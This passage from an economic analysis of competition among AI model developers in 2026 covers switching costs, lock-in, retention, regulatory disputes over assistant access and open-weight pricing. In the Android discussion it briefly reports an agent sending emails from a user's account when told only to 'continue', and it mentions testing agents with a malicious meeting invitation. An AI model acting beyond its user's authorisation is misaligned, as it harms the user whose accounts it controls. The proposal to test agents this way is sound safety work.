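The other 52 companies, which named other platforms, would add only 20 points to the index if each named a different one, and at most 344 if no other platform was larger than Anthropic's. The index was therefore between about 1,790 and 2,120, close to the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. Menlo's 2025 spending shares, with Google at 21 percent, give at least 2,770. Much of the gap is probably because spending shares give large customers more weight than a count of companies does.

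Anthropic ranks first in Ramp's data and a distant third in VentureBeat's. Of the companies that used OpenAI's agent platform, 69 percent made it their main one, compared with 38 percent of those that used Anthropic's. A company can buy Claude for its programmers, or run it on another company's platform, without building its agents on Anthropic's software. The distinction matters for lock-in because the platform may be harder to replace than the model.

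### What it costs to change supplier

Suppose a business spends $100,000 a month on Claude, and a rival offers a model that does the same work for 20 percent less. Switching would save $20,000 a month. The table gives hypothetical switching costs for a company that has used only Claude, and for one that has prepared by using common interfaces and approving a second supplier.

| Part of the switching cost | What the business must do | Unprepared | Prepared |
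|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite instructions tuned to the old model | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Testing | Check the new model on real cases | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Tools | Reconnect databases and other software | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Security | Review how the supplier handles data | $20,000 | $0 |
| Contract | Negotiate terms and obtain approval to buy | $15,000 | $0 |
| Staff habits | Learn where the new model is reliable | $10,000 | $10,000 |
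| Total | | $160,000 | $85,000 |

The unprepared company recovers its switching costs after eight months and the prepared one after just over four. Because a model stays on the price-quality frontier for only months, this difference can determine whether a company switches. If Anthropic matched the rival's price after three months, the unprepared company would have spent $160,000 on the move and saved only $60,000. Frequent changes of leader can therefore discourage switching, even though each one gives customers a new reason to consider it.

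Routing services mainly remove the technical work of switching. An OpenRouter customer has one account and one bill, sends all requests in a single format, and can try another model by changing the model's name in the request. Many AI developers also accept requests written for OpenAI's interface, so a company can do much the same without an intermediary. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for applications to offer data and functions to a model, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. A company that connected three models to 20 tools might need 60 separate connections without such a format, but only 23 with it, because each model and each tool has to support the format only once.

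Buying a model through a cloud company reduces the work of security review and purchasing. A business that already buys from Amazon can add Claude under its existing agreement, and on Google's cloud it can choose between Claude and Gemini. This makes it easier for the customer to leave Anthropic, but not to leave the cloud company.

Under any of these arrangements, a company that changes supplier still has to test the answers and may have to rewrite its prompts, because GPT may follow the same instructions differently from Claude. But a company also has to retest when it moves to a newer model from its existing supplier. If it is already testing Opus 5.5 against Opus 5, adding GPT-6.1 Sol costs much less than a test from scratch. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 66 percent of respondents had moved to a newer model from the same supplier within a year and only 11 percent had changed supplier, so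 companies had an opportunity to compare suppliers far more often than they switched.

Agents are likely to raise switching costs. A person sees a chatbot's answer and can correct it, but an agent may take hundreds of steps and change records along the way, so a company needs more evidence before it trusts a new model. *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, argues that switching costs build up as businesses put workflows, skills and agents on one model. That seems plausible for a company that builds everything on a developer's own agent platform, but less so for one whose instructions and test cases work with any model.

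Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude for Legal, according to a November 2026 *Forbes* report cited by Sacra. Spellbook was able to switch even though its product depended on the quality of the underlying model. It kept some of its spending with Anthropic, which is common when a company uses different models for different tasks. A developer that enters its customers' markets gives them a reason to leave that is unrelated to price or quality.

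### How learning can hold a customer

A business that uses one AI model for long enough learns its weaknesses and how to work around them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study how a developer would set its price if it expected this. In the first of two periods, an established developer chooses a licence fee and how open to be, meaning how much information, how many tools and what rights it makes public. A second company, the deployer, adapts the developer's model and offers users an application built on it. As people use the application, the deployer learns to adapt that model at lower cost. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model and the deployer chooses between the two.

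In a simplified example, adapting either model costs a deployer with no experience $500,000. A year of experience with the established model cuts the cost of adapting it by $200,000, and public tools let the deployer reuse $80,000 worth of that work on the entrant's model. Staying then costs $300,000 and switching costs $420,000, so the entrant has to offer $120,000 in lower fees or better results. If half of the $200,000 saving also carried over to the entrant's model, switching would cost $320,000 and the entrant would have to offer only $20,000.

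Openness therefore helps the established developer by encouraging the deployer to do more with the model now, but hurts the developer by making a rival's model easier to adopt later. Xu and colleagues find three strategies, depending on how much the deployer learns.

| Strategy | Learning | Fee in the first period | Openness | What the deployer does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | Moves to the entrant |
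| Defend | Stronger | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Dominate | Strongest | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | Stays |

*Dominate* offers another explanation for low prices in 2026. A developer may charge little now because customers who use its product heavily gain experience with it, which gives them a reason to stay. The developer can keep these customers without driving competitors out of business, as long as its product remains the cheaper choice once the cost of learning a competitor's is included.

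In their economic model, Xu and colleagues also find that regulators can create an "openness trap" by requiring full openness. A developer that would have chosen Dominate can then no longer keep the deployer, so it loses its reason to charge a low fee and switches to Harvest. The deployer adapts the developer's AI model less in the first period, and this loss can exceed the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other AI models, so its importance depends on how much experience carries over, which nobody has measured well.

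Xu and colleagues' model fits a single-supplier market better than the one Ramp observes, because of two assumptions. They assume that a deployer chooses one AI model at a time, but at least half of the AI buyers in Ramp's sample paid both leading developers in October 2026. A company that uses Claude and GPT side by side gains experience with both, so neither developer benefits as much from the customer's learning. They also assume that the quality of the AI models stays fixed, but new versions arrive every few months, and some of what a deployer learned about Opus 4.8 may be useless with Opus 5.

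### Anthropic's contracts and 900 percent retention

According to its accounts, Anthropic earned 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from charges based on use. Kahn reports that much of its revenue lacks long-term commitments and that contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with limited or no notice. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* described the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

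Yet Sacra gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900 percent. Companies calculate this measure roughly as follows:

net revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now / what the same customers paid a year ago

A result above 100 percent means that increases in spending exceeded the losses from customers who spent less or left. In June, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) had given a cautious estimate of 140 percent and an upper limit of 170 percent.

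High revenue retention does not show that Anthropic's customers cannot leave, because higher spending by those who stay can outweigh the loss of others. Suppose that 100 customers each paid $1,000 last year, and that 40 have since left while the other 60 now pay $15,000 each. Revenue from the original group has risen from $100,000 to $900,000, which is 900 percent retention. A supplier that loses many small customers while a few large ones expand can therefore have the same retention as one that keeps everyone. About 11,900 of Anthropic's customers supplied 74 percent of its revenue in the year to September 2026, and some 40 million supplied the rest.

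A company with high retention can still lose ground to rivals. If last year's customers now spend 12 times as much on AI but only nine times as much with Anthropic, Anthropic's share of their spending has fallen by a quarter. In a market growing this fast, a customer can give much of its new work to OpenAI while its bill from Anthropic still rises.

The retention figure is more useful for showing where Anthropic's growth came from. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of the same period in 2025. If Anthropic measured retention over a similar period, existing customers supplied roughly nine-thirteenths of its revenue, or 69 percent. Most of the growth would therefore have come from existing customers using Claude more.

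Useful evidence about lock-in would include how many customers stay after a price increase, or how they divide their spending between suppliers after a rival releases a better model. The third quarter of 2026 was a mild test of the second. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47 percent, but OpenAI's sales to Ramp businesses grew faster, so customers were evidently able to send additional work elsewhere. Customers can also use less AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described "sticker shock" among companies, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some had already cut back because of the cost.

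Anthropic has been trying to reduce customers' freedom to change supplier. It has to pay for much of its computing power whether or not customers use it. Kahn reports that it increasingly offers multi-year deals that customers cannot cancel, in which they promise to spend a minimum amount in return for a lower price per token.

When a customer has committed to a minimum spend, a rival has to offer a lower price to win some of its work. Suppose a company uses $12 million worth of Claude a year and could move $5 million of that work to OpenAI, which would charge $4 million for it. Without a commitment, moving the work would cut the company's bill to $11 million. With a $10 million minimum, it would pay Anthropic $10 million and OpenAI $4 million, a total of $14 million. Until the company reaches its minimum, using more Claude adds nothing to its bill, so no rival can undercut Anthropic on that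 work. Forrester advises buyers to resist long-term contracts for this reason.

Such contracts were still a small part of the business in the autumn. On September 30 Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn, according to Sacra. That was less than its third-quarter revenue, and some of it may cover several years. This contracted revenue had grown 28 percent since June, but sales had grown faster, so it fell from 93 to 81 percent of quarterly revenue. If it starts to grow faster than sales, contracts will become a more serious barrier to switching than prompts and tools.

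### Are the models becoming easier to exchange?

Customers have little reason to switch if one developer's models are clearly the best. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested whether developers were drawing closer together. It used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The ratings covered 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The paper compared the ratings with 620 days of traffic on OpenRouter.

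The leader's margin over the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026, and its margin over the 50th-ranked model fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 rating points of the leader also grew to 2.4 times its earlier level, which suggests that the margins didn't shrink just because the same few developers released more models. A model with a 100-point lead on this type of scale wins about 64 percent of comparisons, so users would prefer the weaker model's answer in more than a third of cases.

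Raman and colleagues also compared each new model's gains in areas such as coding and creative writing with how far its developer had previously lagged there. Each additional ten points of lag was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. Random errors in the ratings could explain some of this pattern, because a developer with an unluckily low rating will tend to do better next time, but the researchers' checks suggest that they do not explain all of it.

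Use on OpenRouter spread more evenly across developers at the same time. Raman and colleagues found that the concentration index fell 63 percent between January 2025 and August 2026, equivalent to a 2.7-fold rise in the number of equal-sized developers. They caution that OpenRouter handles only a small part of all AI use and that some of its traffic goes through software that picks a model automatically. They also do not claim that leaderboards caused developers to converge.

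The models also did not become interchangeable. Google's and Meta's were relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to a different group. These differences give customers a reason to keep more than one supplier.

In a December 2025 working paper, Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng studied use of AI models on OpenRouter and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure's established corporate customers partly offset OpenRouter's bias toward people who like to experiment. They found rapid turnover among the leading models and estimated that the short-run price elasticity of demand was just above one, meaning that a 10 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 percent. If models were perfect substitutes and switching cost nothing, a small price advantage would attract far more business than that.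 The estimate is consistent with customers switching, but more often for a better model than for a slightly cheaper one.

### RBB Economics' finding of effective competition

The competition consultancy RBB Economics wrote the most favourable assessment of the market, *Generative AI* (2026), on commission from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology firms. The report, published on November 12, covers developments through October and concludes that the evidence is consistent with effective competition. It recommends vigilance rather than broad regulation in advance.

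CCIA's members have included Amazon, Google and Meta, which would have to comply with such regulation. RBB Economics had already reached similar conclusions for CCIA in *Prompt (market) response* (2025) and in a study of Asia and the Pacific, announced in CCIA's *New Economic Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* (2026). CCIA's interest is a reason to check what the figures measure, but it doesn't make them wrong. Fideres, which takes the opposite view of lock-in, often works for claimants in competition cases and has its own interest in finding problems.

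According to the CCIA (2026) summary, 78 percent of companies use two or more families of models and 59 percent use three or more. This agrees with the overlap in Ramp's payments and is strong evidence against lock-in at present. The leader of a well-known coding leaderboard also changed 13 times in 22 months, about once every seven weeks. This shows that no developer could stop improving and stay in first place, although the same three companies could trade first place indefinitely without leaving room for a fourth.

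RBB reports that the three largest American developers' share of use on one developer gateway fell from about 72 percent in June 2025 to 29 percent a year later. Their own traffic could still have grown. If total traffic on the gateway rose fivefold, theirs would have doubled. Cheap models may have taken on new, low-value work without displacing much of what businesses previously bought. Ramp's spending data show a different pattern. In October 2026 the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5 percent of what its customers spent, slightly more than in September. Kharazian nonetheless expects cheaper models to benefit as AI spreads beyond programming, and *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) describes them as a threat to both developers' revenue growth.

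RBB also counts falling prices and the success of start-ups as signs of competition. Start-ups earned about 63 percent of revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36 percent. Most of them buy their models from other companies, so they could thrive even if a single developer dominated the model market. Low prices are likewise consistent with either lasting competition or an expensive contest that some developers will eventually abandon.

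The independent evidence supports RBB's description of 2026: companies used several suppliers and moved work between them when a better model appeared. It gives less reason to expect the same in later years, when more customers may have signed minimum-spending contracts and built agents on one developer's platform. RBB's view of the market also looks more optimistic when the supply of computing power is included. *Competition in GenAI*, a reassessment by Küsters and Kullas for the think tank cep, finds that many of the concerns they raised in March 2024 have come true. They still regard computing power as the most important bottleneck, and a business that moves from Claude to GPT does not increase the supply.

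## Personal assistants: stored memory, default placement and network effects

The businesses that moved work between suppliers in 2026 had staff to test a new model, and many already paid both leading developers. A person who uses an assistant for everyday questions can switch even more easily, by opening another website, but this may not last. Colville (2026) reports in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026. Because these agents act for a person in other services, they need detailed knowledge of that person and access to their accounts. Some of the companies that make them also own the phones, messaging services and office programs through which people reach an assistant.

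### What a user leaves behind

A user loses nothing by leaving a chatbot that has no memory, but an assistant that has kept two years of conversations may know which relatives are vegetarian and how its user likes letters written. An agent also holds permissions. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026) gives the example of rearranging a meeting, for which an assistant may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply. Anyone who changes agent has to decide whether to trust another company with that access, and then grant it.

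BTW Media lists conversation history, stored projects and accumulated preferences among the things people may lose when they switch assistants. Some of these are easier to move than others.

| What the assistant holds | How a user can move it | What may go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Download an archive from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | The new assistant may not read the archive or draw on it |
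| Preferences and memories | Ask the old assistant for a list and paste it into the new one | Anything the old assistant leaves out |
| Projects | Copy files and instructions by hand | The links between files, chats and instructions |
| Account permissions | Grant them again, one service at a time | Access that a service or phone gives only to certain assistants |
| Routines, such as a weekly summary of bills | Set them up again | Corrections the user made along the way |

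Import tools mainly transfer preferences. Anthropic's tool supplies a prompt that asks ChatGPT or another assistant to list everything it has stored about the user, and the user pastes the answer into Claude. Google added a similar tool to Gemini in spring 2026, along with a way to upload old chats. The method takes minutes, but it relies on the old assistant to list its memories fully, and that assistant's developer has no reason to help. Anthropic called its tool experimental and warned that Claude might not incorporate everything.

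The French competition authority's full opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), concludes that portability still has major technical limits despite such tools. European data-protection law gives people the right to receive their personal data in a form that another service can read. Regulators apply this right to data that people provide and data that a service records about their use, but not to what the service infers from that data. An assistant's inferences may be the most useful part of its memory.

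If a new assistant takes six hours to set up and saves its user ten minutes a week compared with the old one, the user needs 36 weeks to recover the setup time. By then, another developer may have the best product. If an import tool cuts the setup to two hours, the user recovers the time in 12 weeks.

People can avoid this choice by using two assistants. The Autorité de la concurrence found that individuals and professionals often do, which limits lock-in. Using two works well for questions but less well for managing a calendar, because two agents with the same permissions can make conflicting changes and each learns only part of what its user wants. Consumers may therefore become less likely to use two assistants as they hand over more tasks, even if switching tools improve.

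### Network effects, user data and outside services

Stored memory helps assistants of every size keep their users. The market can tip toward the largest assistant only if it gains an advantage that smaller ones can't match.

Direct network effects are the weakest of these possible sources of lock-in. Most people use an assistant alone, although ChatGPT has let people invite others into group chats since November 2025, which gives friends some reason to choose the same assistant. Network effects matter more when an assistant is built into a product that already has them. People use WhatsApp because their contacts do, so Meta AI benefits from WhatsApp's network even if it has no network effects of its own.

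The evidence that a data feedback loop exists is better, but it doesn't show that the loop is strong. According to the French authority, established companies use data from their agents to improve the agents' answers, and those that own a search engine have a further advantage in finding relevant documents. It considers this barrier particularly high for general-purpose and news assistants. Yet ChatGPT lost share in the year after May 2025, when it had by far the most usage to learn from. Either the extra data helped little, or Google and others made up for having less of it with money, research and data from elsewhere.

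Outside services could also favour the largest assistant. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to other companies' apps in October 2025, Booking.com, Spotify and Zillow were among the first to build for it. If connecting to an assistant costs a retailer F dollars, and each of the assistant's users brings the retailer v dollars in profit, the connection is worthwhile once the assistant has

n = F/v

users. At a cost of $200,000 and a profit of five cents per user, that is four million people. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all pass this test easily, but a new assistant with one million users does not. Links to outside services are thus more of a barrier to newcomers than an advantage for one leader over another.

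Common standards lower the barrier to supporting more than one assistant. ChatGPT's apps use the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published, so a retailer that has built for ChatGPT can reuse much of the work. If supporting another assistant then costs only $10,000, one with 200,000 users is large enough to be worth supporting. The Autorité de la concurrence warns that this benefit could disappear if a single company controlled the standards.

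A retailer may also refuse an agent access, however many users the agent has. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon argued that Comet put customers' data at risk. The Open Markets Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against monopolies, replied that an agent's success could come to depend on its connections with large platforms instead of its quality. So far, agents send French online shops less than 5 percent of their traffic, but the French authority expects nearly 25 percent by 2030.

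### When would a data lead grow by itself?

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, try to calculate how strong a data feedback loop has to be before one developer pulls away. In their model, a developer's stock of useful data D changes over time at the rate

dD/dt = ηQ − μD

where Q is the number of tokens it serves, η is the useful training data gained per token and μ is the rate at which old data lose their value. The ratio η/μ measures the strength of the loop.

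Zhang and Zhang simulated a market with four developers for values of η/μ between 0.5 and 2.5. One developer started with 10 percent more data than the rest. When the ratio was below about 1.5, that developer's advantage faded and the four ended up with equal shares. Above 1.5, the advantage grew until the developer had the entire market, without any predatory pricing or other misconduct.

They also derive a formula for the threshold. Competition is unstable if

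(ηQ/μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

N is the number of developers, θ is how strongly customers respond to quality, γ is the returns to scale in building models, and α is the weight of computing power relative to data. δ₂ is meant to represent a force that pulls developers back together. With the paper's values, a 1 percent better AI model raises a developer's market share by about 1.9 percent (2.5 × 0.75), and 1 percent more data adds about 0.85 percent to the growth of its capability (1.3 × 0.65). The product of these effects is about 1.6, and δ₂ is 0.6.

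The formula doesn't support the figure of 1.5, although the paper reports a close match. Once a developer's data stock has settled, D equals ηQ/μ, so the first factor in the formula is 1 and the strength of the loop drops out. The condition reduces to 1.6 > 0.6, so the market would tip for any value of η/μ, including those at which the simulation found stable competition. δ₂ is also a problem, because elsewhere in the paper it makes a lagging developer's AI model lose value faster, which would widen a lead instead of closing it. The threshold is therefore a result of one simulation, not an established property of markets with data feedback.

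Few of the inputs come from measurements of AI markets.

| Assumption | Value | Basis given by Zhang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| How far data and computing power can replace each other | Elasticity of 0.83 | Published research on how models improve with scale |
| Returns to scale, γ | 1.3 | Chosen to reflect sudden gains in ability as models grow |
| Weight of computing power, α | 0.35 | Developers' disclosures about their costs |
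| Customers' response to quality, θ | 2.5 | Unnamed estimates |
| Gap term, δ₂ | 0.6 | Loss of market share by old models such as GPT-3 |
| Number of developers, N | 4 | Assumed |
| Strength of the loop, η/μ | 1.2 | Set below the threshold |

Only the first of these values is based on a body of measurements, and the researchers still had to choose the exact number. The disclosures behind α must have been partial, since the paper appeared in January 2026, nine months before Anthropic published its accounts. The most important value, η/μ, has no empirical basis. To estimate it, OpenAI would have to work out how much each conversation improves its next model and how quickly that benefit fades.

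ChatGPT's falling share suggests that the loop was too weak in 2025 and 2026 to overcome other forces. Agents could strengthen it because they produce more useful training data. An agent that books a flight can record whether the booking went through, whereas a chatbot rarely receives data on whether its advice worked.

### The disputes over default placement

Many people will use whichever assistant comes with their phone. In search, Google paid Apple, Samsung and others to make its engine the default. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in Washington in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. His September 2025 remedies also cover the Gemini app. Google did not dominate AI assistants, but Mehta wanted to keep it from using the same methods in that market.

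Those remedies bar Google from signing exclusive contracts for Gemini and from requiring phone makers to install Gemini to get Google's app store. Google can still pay for placement. In December 2025 Mehta limited contracts for a default search engine or AI app to one year, so rivals can bid regularly. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI developers. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed the next month.

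Yearly contracts help a rival only if it can afford to outbid Google, and they have no effect on what Google does with Android. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to let competing assistants use 11 Android features that its own services use. According to Bologa, Google must open six of them to any app, including background access to the microphone, the camera and the contents of the screen. For the other five, such as operating apps through simulated taps and typing, Google may require certification if its own services meet the same conditions. Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, but its draft terms of access are still due on February 1, 2027.

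Google warns that scammers could exploit the rules, because users may waive certification for a particular service. Google has an obvious interest in raising this objection, but Bologa argues that regulators should test it rather than dismiss it. She cites a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from their account after they had told it only to "continue". She proposes testing both Google's assistant and its rivals, for example with a malicious meeting invitation or a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn.

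Meta's dispute is over access to WhatsApp users. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses to exclude other companies' general-purpose assistants, which left only Meta AI. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* explains that the ban applied to companies whose main service was AI. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer its customers. Meta said outside assistants strained systems it had built for other purposes.

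The European Commission opened an investigation in December. Meta let rivals back in to WhatsApp for a fee in March 2026, but the Commission found in April that the prices had much the same effect as the ban, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access, citing a risk of "serious and irreparable harm to competition" (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta had five working days to bring back the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, and must keep them until the case ends.

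The order is provisional. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* notes that the main investigation, into whether Meta abused a dominant position, is ongoing. Such early intervention is unusual, but it makes sense if the Commission is right about how fast the market is moving, since a rival without access for three years may not survive until a final decision.

Elon Musk's xAI and X Corp. sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. Apple had built ChatGPT, and no other outside chatbot, into Siri and other iPhone features. The complaint alleges that this arrangement shuts out competitors such as xAI's Grok and gives OpenAI exclusive access to a stream of users' requests. It also accuses Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case that autumn, without deciding whether the claims were true, and it moved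 on to the exchange of evidence.

Later events have weakened xAI's case. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base a new version of Siri on Google's Gemini models, so OpenAI's place on the iPhone was less secure than xAI suggested in its complaint. ChatGPT has also lost share to competitors that iPhone owners can quickly install. Apple's terms forbid OpenAI to store or train on requests from users who have not signed in to a ChatGPT account, which limits any data advantage. None of this resolves xAI's allegation about App Store rankings.

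### The Open Markets Institute's case against personal agents

All three companies accused of favouring an assistant already owned a product that people were unlikely to give up: Android, WhatsApp and the iPhone. *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), which the institute published in November, centres on this advantage. Colville, who works at the institute, summarises the report's argument. Developers want a single assistant to replace the dozens of apps and websites through which people now shop, travel, read news and deal with the government. Google, Meta and Microsoft can connect their agents to products they already control and distribute those agents in ways that no newcomer can. Users then become locked in, and the company behind the agent can charge merchants high commissions, favour advertisers or use personal data to set individual prices.

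Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products tied to the companies' assistants. These products direct people to the company's own services, share data with its assistant, or do both. The count is a crude measure of power, since Google Keep, a note-taking app, counts as much as Android. But it does show how much an outside assistant would have to connect to in order to match the data Gemini has on someone who uses Google for everything.

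The earlier *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that platform companies will control the first successful agents because people like using familiar services and because platforms can buy or obstruct young competitors. It adds that a challenger could displace today's platforms without changing how the platform economy works, so OpenAI, for example, might replace Google and behave in the same way.

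In January 2026 the institute proposed that any platform that admits AI agents should have to admit all of them on equal terms, as telephone companies had to connect their competitors when governments liberalised that market. A neutral body would set security standards, so that a company such as Amazon could not use safety as a pretext for excluding agents. The new agent providers would have the same duties. In June the institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For*, by Sally Hubbard, called for rules to ensure either that agents serve their users or that users know when an agent is serving a company.

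Equal access would help a rival assistant work on a phone or in a shop, but it wouldn't help a user who can't move their history out of their old assistant. To address this, the French authority recommends that people be able to change agents without significant loss of information or functions.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, already provides some of the necessary law. It requires companies that control operating systems to let users remove a preinstalled agent unless it is essential, and to give other companies' agents the same access to a phone's features as their own agents have. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI* explains that these companies would also have to show users a choice of agents if the Commission designated their own agent as a virtual assistant, browser or search engine.

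The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank sceptical of much competition regulation, thinks these rules may suit agents badly. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* concedes that concerns about entrenched platforms remain important, but argues that the law takes too little account of how AI may change the market. New assistants spread by appearing on many platforms at once, and established companies have to choose between building their own and working with an outside developer. Apple's control of the iPhone, for example, did not give it a competitive assistant, so it needed agreements with OpenAI and Google to use their models.

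### What usage shares say about lock-in

ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from 76.4 to 52.7 percent in the year to May 2026. Gemini's share rose above 23.6 percent, which was the combined share of all ChatGPT's competitors at the start of that year. If the market had been tipping toward its leader, ChatGPT's share would have risen.

The figures do not show that many people left ChatGPT. Its weekly users kept increasing in 2026, and its visits also grew if total traffic rose by more than 45 percent (76.4/52.7 ≈ 1.45). Most of the change therefore probably came from new users who started elsewhere and from ChatGPT users who added a second assistant. Neither group had to give up a stored history, so we can learn little from their choices about how hard that is.

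Gemini's growth is consistent with the institute's view that distribution matters, because Google could place it on Android phones and in Chrome. But Google also released better models over that year and gave long free subscriptions to students and to users in India. Microsoft and Meta had enormous distribution too, yet neither company's assistant was among the three most visited. Website visits understate the use of both, since they exclude Copilot inside Word and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Claude came third without a phone, browser or messaging service of comparable reach behind it. The French authority also observes that OpenAI and Anthropic became important without controlling the whole supply chain, though it expects later entrants to find doing the same expensive.

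On this evidence, owning a platform helps a good assistant substantially and a weak one much less. The evidence mostly concerns chatbots, however. The shares date from May 2026, before most personal agents came out, when few assistants had free access to people's email and calendars. Europe may soon provide a more direct comparison, if competing assistants there get the same access to Android as Gemini. If Gemini's share then falls in Europe but holds up elsewhere, its privileged place on the phone was probably winning it users that the product alone would not have won.

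## Chinese open-weight models as a limit on prices

Stored memories and default placement help a developer keep consumers but do little to keep businesses that buy tokens. If a dominant developer raised its prices, these businesses could switch to open-weight models, most of which come from China. In late 2026, this option kept the prices of small models very low but had less effect on the prices of the most capable ones.

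### How a downloadable model holds prices down

The developer of a closed model sets its price, even when cloud companies resell it. Anyone with enough chips can sell an open-weight model, and customers have little reason to prefer one host to another, because the model is the same. A host that charges well above its serving cost therefore loses business to a cheaper one. Independent hosts also have no training costs to recover. Gahntz compares models in such a market to medicines whose patents have expired.

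Several companies can start selling an open-weight model within days of its release. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and agents, on December 1, 2026. Two days later, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price comparison, listed seven companies selling it for $0.90 to $1.10 per million input tokens and $2.70 to $3.30 per million output tokens. Amazon's standard prices were $1 and $3, which most of the companies matched and one undercut by 10 percent. These similar prices don't prove that Ergo sells near cost, since the other companies may have copied Amazon's prices.

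Amazon also kept some control over who can undercut it. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), a company whose group has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months needs a separate agreement to sell access to Ergo. Amazon could use that agreement to charge large hosts a royalty, which would keep Ergo's price above serving cost.

A customer will pay more for a closed model only if it does something extra. The highest price its developer can charge is

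p(closed) = p(open) + v

where v is what the extra capability is worth to that customer. The value of v varies with the task. It may be close to zero for sorting customer complaints and very large for redesigning a chip.

### What a higher success rate is worth

Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on programming tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65.4 percent of them at an average cost of $1.41 per task, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3 percent. Amazon puts Ergo's cost at a tenth of Opus's, which implies that Opus cost about $14.10 per task.

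Suppose that a customer repeats each task until an attempt succeeds, and that every attempt has the same chance of success, s. The average number of attempts is then 1/s. If each attempt costs p for the model and r for checking the result,

cost per completed task = (p + r) / s

The last column of the table gives the price per attempt at which Opus would cost the customer exactly as much as Ergo.

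| Cost of checking an attempt | Ergo, per completed task | Opus 5.5, per completed task | Break-even price of an Opus attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.16 | $16.53 | $1.84 |
| $20 | $32.74 | $39.98 | $7.92 |
| $40 | $63.32 | $63.42 | $14.01 |
| $100 | $155.06 | $133.76 | $32.27 |

If automatic tests can check the work for free, Ergo is nearly eight times cheaper, and Anthropic would have to cut Opus's price by 87 percent to match it. Each dollar spent on checking lets Anthropic charge about 30 cents more. The two models cost the same overall when checking costs about $40, or 40 minutes of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. When checking costs more than that, Opus is cheaper overall, even at ten times Ergo's price.

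In practice a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so a customer may prefer to send Ergo's failures to Opus. Trying Ergo on everything and Opus on the remaining 34.6 percent costs

$1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10 = $6.29

per task, less than half the cost of using Opus for everything, as long as the customer can spot failures cheaply. Anthropic would then lose about two-thirds of the work from a customer that still needs Opus for the rest.

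Amazon chose these tasks and has an interest in the result. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, notes that the company left DeepSeek out of its comparison. He also reports that Ergo scores 38 on an index by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, compared with 47 for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The difference in cost also varies with the work. In Bien's *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, a software developer describes giving both models the transcript of his podcast and asking for titles, links and a summary. The job cost $1.04 with Opus and between $0.21 and $0.35 with Ergo, so Opus was three to five times as expensive rather than ten. Opus returned 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, and it asked before including a personal topic. Bien thought this was worth the higher price, a difference of at most 83 cents.

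### From DeepSeek's 2024 price cut to R1

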